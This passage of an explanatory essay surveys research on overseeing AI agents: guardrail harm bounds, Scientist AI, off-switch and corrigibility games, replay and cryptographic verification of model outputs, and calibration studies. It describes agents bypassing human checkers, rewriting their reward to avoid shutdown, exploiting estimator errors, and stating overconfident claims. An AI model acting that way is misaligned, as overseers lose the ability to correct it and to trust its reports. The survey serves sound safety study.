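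Little criticism of this assumption has been published. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft that the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, calls the reasoning circular. To know that the list contains an adequate theory of the world, a developer would already need the kind of assurance that the bound was supposed to provide. The draft adds that the bound has no fallback if the assumption fails. That is slightly too strong, since Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent observations, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and a theory could predict the shop's daily logs almost perfectly and still be wrong about a deletion that has never happened before. The draft's conclusion therefore holds for the harm bound.

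The circularity is only partial, because a developer can lengthen the shortlist by lowering α without knowing which theory is true. A longer list is less likely to omit the true theory, but it also makes the checker block more actions, since one alarming theory is enough to block an action. If a million theories start with equal weights, a 5% failure probability requires α below 0.00000005. Almost any theory that the evidence hasn't refuted then stays on the shortlist, and the checker may block nearly everything.

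Evidence can't always remove the wrong theory. Suppose one theory treats harm as "orders were lost" and another as "the log recorded lost orders". As long as the log works, both predict the same observations, so more data doesn't change their relative weights. If the log fails, the evidence will favour the theory about the log. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both theories stay on the shortlist until the first failure. The checker could then block an action that tampers with the log, provided the theory about real losses counts tampering as harm.

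### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its "yes" features that appear on a hidden list. The reward from each pull varies randomly around that average. The theories are the 1,024 possible lists, all with equal starting weights.

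An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if a reward exceeds a set level, which makes the machine explode. The agent favours machines with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to explode. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Before each pull, a guardrail (a program that can reject an action) estimates the probability of an explosion and blocks the pull if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared the product rule and the shortlist rule with the plain weighted average and with a guardrail that had access to the hidden list.

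The results for the shortlist rule depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected a pull and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The product rule was about as restrictive as the shortlist rule with a low α.

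A 95% guarantee in this game would require α below 0.00005, which is so low that the agent can do hardly anything. With a large α, the rule overestimated the risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for machines that weren't very dangerous. When the true probability of an explosion was 0.5, the rule usually underestimated it. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound to the average at settings that leave the agent useful, although a small game with a known list of theories can't show how the rules would compare elsewhere.

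Even the guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Likewise, in the shop, a limit on the risk of each command doesn't limit the total risk of a long job unless that limit shrinks as the number of commands grows.

In practice, nobody can list and weigh every theory of a real company's systems, so a neural network would have to approximate the weights and search for the cautious theory when a decision is made. That network would make errors, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit them.

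### Scientist AI as a guardrail

In 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without pursuing goals. It could help with research and serve as the risk estimator for an agent. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea. LawZero's July 2026 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, describes a guardrail that would examine the actions of other AI systems and block those likely to cause harm.

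The accompanying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), concerns the danger, left aside by the 2024 bounds, that the estimator might have goals and skew its estimates to serve them. It relies on two design choices. The first is to label the training data so that "someone claimed X" is a different statement from "X". The predictor then has to explain what people write, including their goals and deceptions, rather than imitate it. The second is to train the predictor only by comparing its predictions with a fixed set of data, so that it is never rewarded for what happens after people read them. Scoring only erased messages has a similar purpose.

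In the proposed guardrail, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm twice, once assuming the system releases an answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds for release exceed those for withholding by at least a threshold amount.

On this scale, the guardrail is stricter about small risks than large ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2% (an increase of 0.70) but release one that raised the risk from 50% to 60% (an increase of 0.41). The rule also relies on withholding being the safe choice. If the shop's agent has already moved half of the orders to a new table, stopping it could do more damage than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis, and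 that a guardrail for actions needs a safe default action.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that random initial settings could produce are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

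The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends mainly on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They describe a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors made each necessary error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They note that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful, since a predictor with one wrong belief about a kind of conversation could make the same error on every turn.

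For *C*, they argue that training should not favour dangerous predictors if it never rewards consequences. This is plausible but unmeasured, and neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. Random settings would almost never yield a predictor as good as a trained one, so simple sampling can't cover the predictors that perform that well, which matter most.

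The theorem also defines danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would derive from the training data. If those data contain no sign that the accounting service exists, the predictor could be perfectly honest and still miss the harm. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built around the predictor, or attacks through manipulated input, although Bengio and colleagues expect the labelling of claims to give some protection against such attacks. They assume without proof that many individually acceptable answers won't add up to an unacceptable total risk. The paper gives requirements for labelling the training data but no finished method, and it reports no tests of a trained predictor. It therefore provides no experimental support for an executive's statement in the press release that Scientist AI is "the ideal solution" for monitoring the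 most advanced systems.

### Why a system might leave its off switch alone

Blocking works only if the agent can't get around the checker, or has no reason to. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced the off-switch game to study whether an agent would have such a reason. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person, who then either lets it act or switches it off. The agent and the person receive the same payoff, but only the person knows whether the action is good.

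Suppose deleting the column is worth +10 to the shop if it is safe and −20 if it isn't, and the agent believes it is safe with probability 0.7. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent waits for an engineer who always judges correctly, the good change goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The agent avoids an expected loss of 6 by waiting. It has this incentive even without a rule requiring obedience, because its goal is the same as the engineer's and she has information it lacks.

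Now suppose the engineer errs with probability *e*, whether the change is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 only if *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If false alarms and missed dangers have different rates, *f* and *m*, the value is 7 − 7*f* − 6*m*. An engineer who never missed a dangerous change but blocked 90% of the safe ones would leave the shop with a value of 0.7, less than if the agent had acted alone. Realistic values for these rates can come only from records of actual use.

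The more certain the agent is, the better the checker has to be:

| Agent's belief that the change is safe | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect checker | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 78% | 3.4 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9.7 | 6% |

Overconfidence can therefore lead an agent to bypass a useful checker. In the shop's records, the agent was right in only 78% of the cases where it stated 90% confidence. Suppose it believes the 90% figure and the engineer errs 20% of the time. It then values waiting at 6.8 and acting at 7, so it acts. With the true figure of 78%, waiting is worth about 5.4 and acting 3.4. The agent makes the wrong choice because its estimate is miscalibrated, even though it has the same aims as the shop.

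The calculation also leaves out the value of the engineer's time. At 97% confidence, waiting for a perfect checker gains only 0.6, so waiting isn't worthwhile if the delay loses more than that.

### When each side has its own information

The engineer in the original game knows everything the agent knows, but in practice the agent may have read thousands of files that she has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They find that the best joint plan can require the agent to act without asking, even when both sides share the same payoff and the person is perfectly rational.

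Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability. The agent obtains a piece of code that is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, also with equal probability. The user knows the version but not the type of code, and the agent knows the type of code but not the version. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

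| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails.

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she switches the agent off. On version 2.0, running the code is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she lets the code run. The two versions are equally likely, so the average payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

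The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields 3 or −1. Modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the user stops it. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. Under this plan, the agent bypasses the user half of the time, even though its only aim is to benefit her.

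If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it should decide, even if it doesn't know the whole situation. Garber and colleagues prove that there is a best plan in which the agent always waits if its observations add nothing to the person's, and one in which it never waits if the person's observations add nothing to the agent's. Neither result applies to the File Deletion Game, because each side's observations add something to the other's.

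This changes if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. The person then becomes the better-informed side, and the agent can always wait without loss. In the File Deletion Game, the agent only needs to tell her which type of code it has. She then runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This is more than 7/4, and she makes every decision. This result suggests that, in the shop, a request for approval should include what the agent has found and not just a rating of "low".

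It would be natural to expect that any improvement in the person's information makes the agent wait more often. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second version of the game. There are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

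If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the agent to wait for her decision every time. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run code A at once and wait only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent asks her half as often.

This is because the user can learn which code the agent has from whether it waits. If the agent always waited and the user saw the full version number, she would stop everything on version 1.0 to avoid the crash that code B causes, and the average would be 7/6. If the agent waits only when it has code B, she can still prevent that crash, and the pair also gains the +1 from running code A on version 1.0.

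Similar reversals occur when the agent has less information, when the agent can send more messages, and when the person can send fewer. In one constructed example, one extra message changes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. Better information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, so in these cases the person is better served but has less control.

That last guarantee depends on a sophisticated user. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked. Giving this user more information can lower the payoff, and an agent could then do better by keeping her less informed.

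Whether less control is bad depends on how well the payoff describes what the person wants. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may leave out some of her preferences. If the shop also wants a person to answer for every deletion, 7/4 isn't the full value of the second plan. The games last only one round, and giving feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues show that giving the checker more information doesn't reliably increase deference, but they leave open how often it reduces deference outside mathematical models.

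### When the system and the checker want different things

These results all assume that the agent and checker have exactly the same payoff. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) relaxed that assumption. In the shop's example, suppose training rewarded the agent for finished jobs, so that a deletion that destroys orders is worth +5 to the agent instead of −20. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 to the agent, while waiting for a perfect engineer is worth only 7, because she will block the harmful deletion. The agent therefore gains 1.5 on average by bypassing her, while the shop loses 6.

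A small disagreement doesn't always have this effect. If the agent valued the harmful change at −2, it would still wait for a perfect engineer, since the two would agree on which changes to block. But it would tolerate an error rate of only about 8% from the engineer, compared with 46% when it fully shares the shop's losses.

A designer might therefore want the agent to accept shutdown whatever else it values. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out conditions for this property, called corrigibility. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them as follows:

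- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any agents that it creates also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. If the designer rewards the agent for being switched off, the agent still has a reason to resist when the reward is too small, and has a reason to provoke a shutdown when it is too large.

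Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutdown yields zero reward for ever, the agent can rewrite its own reward to a constant more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophic states carry a positive reward. An agent that maximises its total reward would therefore rewrite the reward or enter a catastrophic state instead of shutting down. The result is limited because it assumes that the reward is wrong about catastrophes and that the agent can change it.

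Nayebi's solution scores five things separately: waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights fall so steeply that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. In the File Deletion Game, for example, the task score ranges from −5 to +5, so it can vary by at most 10 points. With a weight of 25 on waiting and 1 on the task, acting (scored −1) instead of waiting (scored +1) lowers the weighted sum by 50 points.

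By the single-round theorem, such an agent always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. Nayebi notes that this holds however the information is divided, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found disappear. This is because the agent is now rewarded directly for waiting, whether or not waiting serves the user. In the File Deletion Game, the agent gives up the plan worth 7/4. The user then gets an average of 1 if the agent says nothing, but can reach 2 if it truthfully reports the type of code.

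Nayebi proves that accepting shutdown doesn't imply that an agent is beneficial, or the reverse. In the shop example, an agent that always waits is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is negative if the engineer errs more than 54% of the time. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions: the person switches the agent off whenever the action's expected value is lower than that of stopping, and stopping is worth at least zero on average. The first assumption is hard to meet for a checker who may see only part of the situation.

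In practice, developers would have to train the five scores, and the trained versions would contain errors. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure in one round is at most a constant times the largest error over every possible course of events. A test set shows only the errors on the cases it contains, so a bound calculated from it may be too low if the missing cases have larger errors. The shop's records, for instance, contain no case in which the agent could have disabled the approval step.

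Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the shutdown conditions. Checking only a fixed number of steps is feasible, and a developer could prove the result to an outsider with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that establishes a claim without revealing the data behind it.

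## Rerunning the computation and proving it was done

The shop's record of past answers helps the engineer only if the same model produced today's 97%, and she usually can't tell whether it did. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference version's. It also mentions a fault at the AI company Anthropic that kept its software from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A checker can detect such changes by rerunning the computation, or the operator (the company running the model) can supply a cryptographic proof or a statement signed by trusted hardware.

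### How replay works

1. The operator commits to the model's weights and settings by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes.
2. For each request, it also commits to the input, the output and the random seed, a number that fixes every random choice in picking tokens. The operator shouldn't choose the seed, because the choice influences the answer.
3. The checker then draws a random sample of outputs and obtains the data behind them.
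4. It reruns the model on each sampled input and compares the results.

For an agent, the input includes every file it read and every reply it got from other software. The shop's database will have changed by the time of the check, so the operator has to save what the agent saw. The checker also has to use the full prompt, because the text before an answer can change the probabilities a model assigns to that answer.

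The checker has less work than the operator. A model writes one token at a time, but the checker already has the finished text and can feed it to the model all at once to get the scores at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this method at three to five times that of generation.

### How many outputs to rerun

If the checker reruns each output with a probability of 1%, a falsified output escapes with a probability of 0.99. With 300 falsified outputs, the chance of catching at least one is

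1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

| Falsified outputs | 1% rerun | 5% rerun | 10% rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, but it assumes that the operator can't predict the sample and that a rerun always exposes a falsified output. If reruns expose only half of the falsified outputs, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

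False alarms can be the bigger problem. Suppose a service produces a million outputs, 300 of them falsified. The checker reruns about 10,000 and can expect three of those to be falsified. If the comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, those three are mixed in with about 100 false alarms.

Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a fault or substitution that affects many outputs than a single altered figure, which it will probably miss. For the database change, the engineer would do better to hold the change and ask for a rerun of that one answer.

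### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs, the chips that run most language models, add up thousands of products at each step, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

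The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two nearly tie, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, although the software always took the token with the highest score. If "97" and "95" nearly tie in the shop's case, an honest rerun could print 95.

One remedy is to fix the order of operations. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models, offer modes meant to do this. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes on a single type of GPU and compared all the token scores bit by bit. One test closely resembles the checker's shortcut, because it compares the scores from writing a text token by token with the scores from reading the finished text. The table gives the number of exact matches out of 384. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are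 two implementations of attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another.

| Program and mode | Attention | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 3 | 3 |
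| Vosti | Triton | 384 | 384 |

A checker who relied on the word "deterministic" could therefore find mismatches in almost every honest output. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, since the existing modes may be designed for something narrower. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also comes with a machine-checked proof that the scores don't depend on how the server groups requests or reuses earlier work. The proof assumes a correct compiler and a fixed model and platform, so it doesn't guarantee the same bits on another type of chip.

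Exact reproducibility slows a server down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. Vosti is slower still, although it generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. The LLM-42 system makes only selected requests deterministic, so an operator could reserve the extra work for important answers, such as the approval of a database change.

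Replay can also cover training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It exactly reproduced all 2,100 tested steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 15,000 clean traces. If the shop's supplier claimed to have tuned the agent on a particular dataset, this kind of check could test that claim.

### Setting a tolerance

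If the operator and the checker use different chips or software, the checker has to accept small differences. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues compare the model's activations. Every 32 tokens, the operator saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer, which rounding affects least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes those activations.

A computer stores such a number as an exponent, which gives its size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects an output if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree. In the tests, honest reruns on other GPUs and with other attention code had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Outputs written under hidden extra instructions had at least 67, and outputs from a different model at least 125.

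TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing measurements from the same experiments, so the perfect score was partly a result of that choice. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the method took the operator only 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took only 81 milliseconds.

The fingerprint has trouble detecting quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and Karvonen and colleagues report that a single threshold for all models misses such changes. A more important limitation for stated confidence is that the fingerprint shows what the declared model computes when it reads a text, but not that the model wrote it, so it can't establish that the model chose "97" rather than "60".

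Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, tests that choice. It relies on a common way of picking tokens, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total. With the seed, the checker can regenerate the random numbers. If ℓᵢ is the score of token *i*, *g*ᵢ its random number and *T* the temperature (a setting for how much chance affects the choice), the gap for the claimed token *c* is

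gap = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + *T*·*g*ᵢ) − (ℓ_c + *T*·*g*_c)

The gap is zero if the checker's top token is the claimed one. Suppose the checker gets totals of 14.20 for "97", 14.19 for "95" and 9.10 for "60". A claimed "95" has a gap of 0.01, which rounding could explain, while a claimed "60" has a gap of 5.10. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs on trusted machines.

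Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations, and scored detection only at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Reliably detecting a switch to 4-bit weights or a wrong seed took about 100 to 500 tokens on the two smaller models. Detecting that only the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Detection was weaker for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from different GPUs. The standard average then couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a fault that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. The checker could solve this either by using the same equipment as the operator or by giving more weight to rare large gaps.

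Whoever sets the tolerance must also decide what counts as the same computation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one popular program, run honestly, produced differences about as large as those caused by 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline, but say that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. A tolerance loose enough to accept the program would also accept some cost-cutting that a user might want to catch.

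Token-DiFR needs more than the one or two tokens of a stated confidence to give a reliable result, so in practice it tests the service over a batch of answers. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, and it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't test how the software picked the tokens.

### Replay without handing over the weights

All these comparisons require the model's weights, so they suit open models and companies that check their own servers. The supplier of a closed model won't normally give its weights to a customer. With an open model, a customer can avoid needing an agreed seed by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token, but the result covers only requests with that setting.

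Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a harder version of this problem, in which rival states check each other's AI work without revealing models, data or code. One of their options is a small cluster of chips that both sides can physically secure. The operator would load its weights into the cluster, which would rerun parts of the declared work, and only the verdict would need to leave. Both sides would have to trust the cluster and the way they jointly guard it, but the checker would never hold the weights.

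Replaying declared work can't reveal work that the operator never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore pair it with sensors, such as power meters, that estimate a data centre's total computing so that the checker can see whether the declared work accounts for it. They also discuss staff interviews, whistleblower protection, and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and describes much of the technology as unbuilt or untested. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical measures until research advances considerably.

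### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the checker confirm a computation without rerunning it. The operator encodes the values from every step as polynomials and commits to them. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so if one step is wrong, a test at a random point will almost certainly fail. The checker needs the proof and a commitment to the weights, but not the weights themselves.

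Until recently, such proofs took too long for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The paper's own protocol verifies a proof in about 12 milliseconds, but that proof contains only the values along a path through the network, so the two systems aren't directly comparable.

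Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model that covers a prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens. One GPU produced it in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers every token of the reply, the random choices and where the reply stops. Under standard assumptions about hash functions, Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2^(−103) per attempt, counting the computing work each attempt requires. The timings are the developer's own, but the code is public.

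*Beyond Training* (2026) judges the overhead of such proofs to be "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability", and none of the four vendors it examined sells them. Sable's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover, which is a lot to add to every reply. But if the operator had to prove only a random 1% of replies, the extra computing time would be 41% to 50%, and a shop could easily afford 6.4 cents before a risky deletion.

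Sable can't prove ordinary GPU arithmetic, so it also requires replacing the original model with a version that works entirely in whole numbers. On a standard text, the two models' top tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. A calibration record for the original may therefore not apply to the replacement, and the shop would have to collect a new one.

Sable doesn't protect the weights either. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so it is for open models. By Solberg's account, Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, and it has produced proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. Its default proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after 1,024 tokens of text. That could be enough to verify a stated confidence such as "97" if the number is a single token and the software always takes the top choice, but FlashProve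 doesn't check tokens chosen at random.

The checker still has to trust the verification software and the mathematical assumptions, and has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights. If the weights are hidden, somebody has to confirm that they belong to the model whose record the shop relies on.

### Trusted hardware

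With trusted hardware, a chip measures the code it loads and signs a statement about what it ran. The checker verifies the signature without seeing the weights. The chip doesn't have to compute a long proof, so the main expense may be the equipment. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of the necessary security features are already common because they help against hackers, but that operators may need to replace chips that lack adequate protection.

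Here the checker has to trust the chip's design, its manufacturer and everyone who could have tampered with it or its keys. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. It may be reasonable for the shop to trust a well-known chipmaker, but rival states would have much more reason to suspect a hidden flaw.

### What a successful replay leaves open

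A successful replay shows that a number came from the declared model, not that it is right. If a checker replayed the 100 answers that the shop had given 90% confidence, it would get 90% every time, although 22 of the answers were wrong. A cryptographic proof or a signed statement has the same limit.

Someone who studies calibration can still use replay to check that the record came from the system now in use. If the supplier had moved the agent to 4-bit weights last week, the 200 old answers might be little help in judging today's 97%.

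### Whether text can carry evidence of the computation

The agent also claimed to have considered the state of the backups. Replay would reproduce that claim but would not show whether the model had considered them internally. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) tested whether a text can contain evidence of one particular internal state.

Belay built small networks for an arithmetic task in which two routes lead to the same answer. From four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the network computes

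*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16
*z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16
*y* = *z*₃ mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), *z*₂ is 4, *z*₃ is 5 and the answer *y* is 5. If the experimenter replaces *z*₂ with 12, *z*₃ becomes 13, but the answer is still 5. The design forces every computation through *z*₂ and *z*₃, and changing *z*₂ did change the later steps as predicted.

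During each run, trusted software records *z*₂ and protects the record with a secret key. The verified value then influences the wording of a short report. At 24 places in the report, the text generator can use any of eight interchangeable words, and each of the 16 possible values of *z*₂ makes a different set of four words slightly more likely. A detector adds up the evidence from eight such reports and picks the value that fits best.

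Belay ran this on 128 matched pairs, each with one natural run and one altered run that gave the same answer. The detector identified the right state in both runs of all 128 pairs in four evaluations, two with a simple network and two with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Zero failures in 128 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

The wording carries this information only because the trusted software reads the state and passes it to the text generator. Belay acknowledges that the text isn't proof for someone who doesn't trust that software, and that a separate signed record would be simpler and stronger where it can be stored. The reports had fixed content and a small vocabulary, and Belay didn't test whether the pattern survives editing.

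Another experiment trained three transformers only to give the right answer, without teaching them *z*₂ or *z*₃. All three learned the task perfectly. In one, Belay searched for *z*₂ at 20 places with linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to the activations. No probe met the standard set in advance. The best identified *z*₂ 23.8% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, so the activations held some information about it, but the probes found no state clear enough to record. The model may represent the value in a way that linear probes can't read, or may not compute it as a separate step.

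Belay leaves open how to find or build suitable states in large language models. Without such a state, the trusted software would have nothing to record when the shop's agent claims to have weighed the backups.

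## Experiments on stated confidence and on claims about finished work

Replay doesn't show how often an agent is right when it states a confidence level such as 97%. Researchers measure this by giving models tasks with known answers and scoring their reports. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later studies, mostly of models with much more training after the initial stage, have mainly found overconfidence.

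### Confidence on questions with known answers

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All four are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers asked questions from five sets in four different ways, and each time the model had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

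On two older sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the models answered over 90% of the questions correctly, and their confidence was close to their accuracy. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA, which require more analysis. Every model scored below 40% on SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions that GPT-4 got wrong at least once each. Yet Gemini and o3-mini stated 85% to 100% confidence in most of their answers on the three harder sets. A model that states 85% confidence on questions where it is right 40% of the time has an ECE of 45 points. Claude was the best calibrated of the four overall, but it was also overconfident.

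Across the five sets, Gemini's ECE rose almost exactly as its accuracy fell (correlation −1), while Claude's correlation was weaker (−0.69). Each figure comes from only five points. A simple explanation for the pattern is that if a model gives every question the same high confidence, its ECE is that confidence minus its accuracy, so it looks well calibrated on easy questions and badly calibrated on hard ones. The shop's agent could likewise build an excellent record on small edits without being any better at recognising a dangerous deletion.

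Training may be part of the cause. Mei and colleagues cite an ECE of 0.7, which makes sense only in percentage points, on part of MMLU for the original GPT-4 before its training on human feedback. All four reasoning models did worse. The researchers point out that the objectives used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, aren't proper scoring rules, so they don't specifically reward accurate probabilities.

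Newer models can show the same mismatch. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to identify which answer came from a teenager. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. It was also the most self-critical when explaining its mistakes, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations. This is one narrow task, but it shows that fluent self-criticism does not always indicate good judgement.

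### Longer reasoning and a second look

More reasoning can improve or worsen calibration. Mei and colleagues varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little while ECE rose much more, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

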